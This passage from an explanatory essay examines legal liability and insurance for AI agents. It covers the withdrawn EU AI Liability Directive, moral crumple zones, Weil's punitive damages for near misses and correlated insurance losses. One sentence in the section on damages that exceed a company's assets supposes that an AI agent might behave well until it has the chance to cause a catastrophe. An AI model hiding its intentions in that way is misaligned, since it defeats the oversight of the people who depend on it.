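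Victims in some countries may also have to wait, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies and each member state has to pass its own law. Januschewsky points out that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have applied to the claimants and losses that national law already recognised, including claims by companies and, in some countries, claims for purely financial losses.

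It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have helped claimants who could prove that a company had broken a duty but not that the breach had caused the harm. If the developer of the forty banks' model had skipped a legally required test, for example, the court could have presumed that the omission caused the agents to misread the notices.

Without it, claimants who fall outside product liability depend on 27 national systems with very different rules on evidence. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the chain from a model's developer to the firm that uses the model.

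The withdrawn directive would have done little for the subcontractor. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so the right to disclosure would not have applied, and the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. In Germany, for example, negligence law also generally doesn't cover purely financial loss.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to try again to pass AI liability rules, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. A Green member compared AI to ordinary goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for personal injury, which the revised directive already covers, but less well for a misdirected bank transfer.

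### What a signature does to liability

A person who approves an agent's action may end up taking the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and that this protects the system's reputation and its makers.

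One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised for. They made serious mistakes, but public accounts concentrated on these and paid less attention to the aircraft's design, which had left the pilots out of practice and then required them to take over at the worst moment.

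The law can divide blame between a company and the person supervising its machine. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television programme on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for weak safety management and poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

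The standard reply to Elish is that a named person who may face consequences has a reason to check. The Arizona crash also supports this reply, because an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. If nobody is personally accountable for watching a machine, people will watch it even less carefully than they do now.

Both arguments are sound, and which applies depends on how much control the person had. A safety driver can look at the road, but doctors at Cigna who signed refusals at 1.2 seconds each could not have read the files at the pace their employer allowed. A fair court would ask whether the signatory had the time, evidence and authority to find the fault, and would hold the firm responsible for faults the signatory could not have found. Utah's agreement with Doctronic goes to the opposite extreme by shielding doctors who only lend their names to prescriptions.

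Blame and compensation also follow different rules. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but not in the same way for an AI agent's. A careless human approver can therefore make it easier for a victim to recover money from the firm. A bank that removed all human approval would lose a safeguard, but it would also remove the employee whose negligence a claimant could most easily prove.

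The developer, on the other hand, may benefit from having someone else's employee approve the AI's actions. California's law stops a developer from blaming the AI but lets it argue that another person was partly or wholly at fault. An approver who has two seconds to review each payment would then help the developer in court but help no one else. The EU's revised directive handles this better. If a defect and a third party's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party.

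Courts could discourage empty signatures by ordering firms to disclose how long approvers spent on each case.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a firm has $2 billion in assets and runs an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in losses. The expected harm is $50 million a year. But the firm can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is

0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

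A safety measure that removed the risk for $10 million a year would save society $40 million on average, but the firm would lose $8 million by buying it. Victims of the disaster would receive at most four cents for each dollar lost, before legal costs. These figures hold even if the courts work perfectly, every victim sues and the firm is liable without proof of fault.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that came close to a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger disaster the company risked, and courts would impose them for an accident the company can still pay for, since it couldn't pay for the catastrophe itself.

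In the example, the firm escapes responsibility for $48 billion of a possible $50 billion loss. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H the harm, A the firm's assets and q the yearly chance of a near miss that reaches court, the extra damages for each near miss should be

p(H − A) / q

If the chance of a near miss is 5% each year, the damages come to $48 million divided by 0.05, or $960 million. The firm could pay that, and the risk of having to would make the $10 million safety measure worth buying.

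If near misses are rarer, the required award soon exceeds what the firm can pay. If q is 1% a year, the award would have to be $4.8 billion, more than twice what the firm owns. For the award to stay within $2 billion, q must be at least 2.4%, so near misses have to be about 24 times as common as catastrophes. Some dangers may produce no near misses. Weil recognises that an agent capable of a catastrophe might behave well until it had the opportunity to cause one.

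The formula also requires a court to estimate p, which nobody can measure. If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award for the same near miss ranges from $96 million to $9.6 billion. Weil's proposal would also require a change in the law, because courts in most states can award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour.

The US Constitution may also be an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. For a near miss that caused $5 million of damage, that suggests a ceiling of around $45 million. The court has let juries consider the harm the defendant's conduct was likely to cause, which helps Weil's argument, but it has also said juries may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case.

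The most practical objection is that companies would hide their near misses. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. If such an announcement could cost $960 million, the company's lawyers would want much more time before making it. Aviation law, by contrast, keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits. Weil's damages would therefore work best alongside compulsory incident reporting with heavy penalties for concealment. They would also require a victim willing to sue.

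### Insurers as reviewers

Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, which would make more money available to victims. If the firm in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the expected payment would rise from $2 million to $12 million a year. The insurer would pay most of that, so it would want to know what the agent was doing.

Insurers have long inspected dangerous machinery. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has sent engineers to examine customers' boilers since 1866. An insurer deciding whether to cover an AI payment agent might ask which model it uses, what it may do without approval and whether anyone has tried to trick it. The insurer can charge more for weak controls, make cover conditional on improvements or refuse to sell a policy. It can also refuse to pay a claim if the customer lied.

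Customers choose and pay their insurers, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. But an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims, so it has more reason to be strict than an auditor on a fixed fee, up to the policy limit. An insurer that pays at most $10 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $20 million or $20 billion.

Insurers may also inspect less than the theory predicts. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce their customers' risks. Inspections cost money, and a customer who dislikes them can buy from another insurer that only asks for a questionnaire.

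Many insurers are avoiding AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and similar risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. A company that doesn't read its renewal documents may not realize that its AI agent is uninsured. Utah avoids this in its newer agreements by requiring insurance that explicitly covers AI.

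The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An agent's supplier can have outside auditors check the agent against the standard, and certification can help the supplier get insurance.

A standard specific to agents is useful, especially since American bank supervisors have left agents out of their guidance on models. But the company behind it has a commercial interest in wide adoption. It would have a much stronger reason to keep the standard strict if it bore the losses on the agents it insured than if it earned a commission and passed the losses to larger insurers, so buyers should ask who pays when a certified agent fails.

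### Why insurers fear forty claims at once

In the forty-bank example, each bank sends £10 million to the wrong accounts. Suppose one insurer covers all forty, none of the money comes back, and each bank has a 1% chance of such a loss each year. The insurer expects to pay £4 million a year whether the agents fail separately or together. But it must also hold enough capital to cover a bad year, and its investors want a return on that capital, assumed here to be 8%.

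| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | £4 million | £4 million |
| Capital the insurer holds | £30 million | £400 million |
| Chance that claims exceed the capital | About 1 in 1,450 | None |
| Yearly cost of the capital at 8% | £2.4 million | £32 million |
| Premium per bank, before other costs | £160,000 | £900,000 |

The shared fault makes insurance more than five times as expensive. An insurer with £30 million that wrongly assumed the faults were unrelated would go bankrupt in the first bad year, and most of the banks would go unpaid. The insurer would struggle to discover the mistake beforehand, because most years pass without a claim in either case, about two in three with unrelated faults and 99 in 100 with a shared fault. A long quiet period might even encourage the insurer to cut its price.

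An insurer can protect itself by asking every customer which model its agents use. It can then see which firms share a model, information that a bank's own validators lack, and it has a reason to act on it. After covering ten banks that use the same model, it might charge the eleventh more, which would give that bank a financial reason to choose a different supplier. But a different supplier's model may still make the same mistakes, as the trading experiments suggested, so the insurer would also have to test the models against each other.

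Some losses will be too large for any private insurer to cover. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Reactor operators now have to buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, every operator contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The law also caps the industry's total liability, so victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for compensation beyond the cap.

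A similar pool for AI developers would enlarge the fund for victims and give each developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. American reactor operators already inspect one another's plants through an institute the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.
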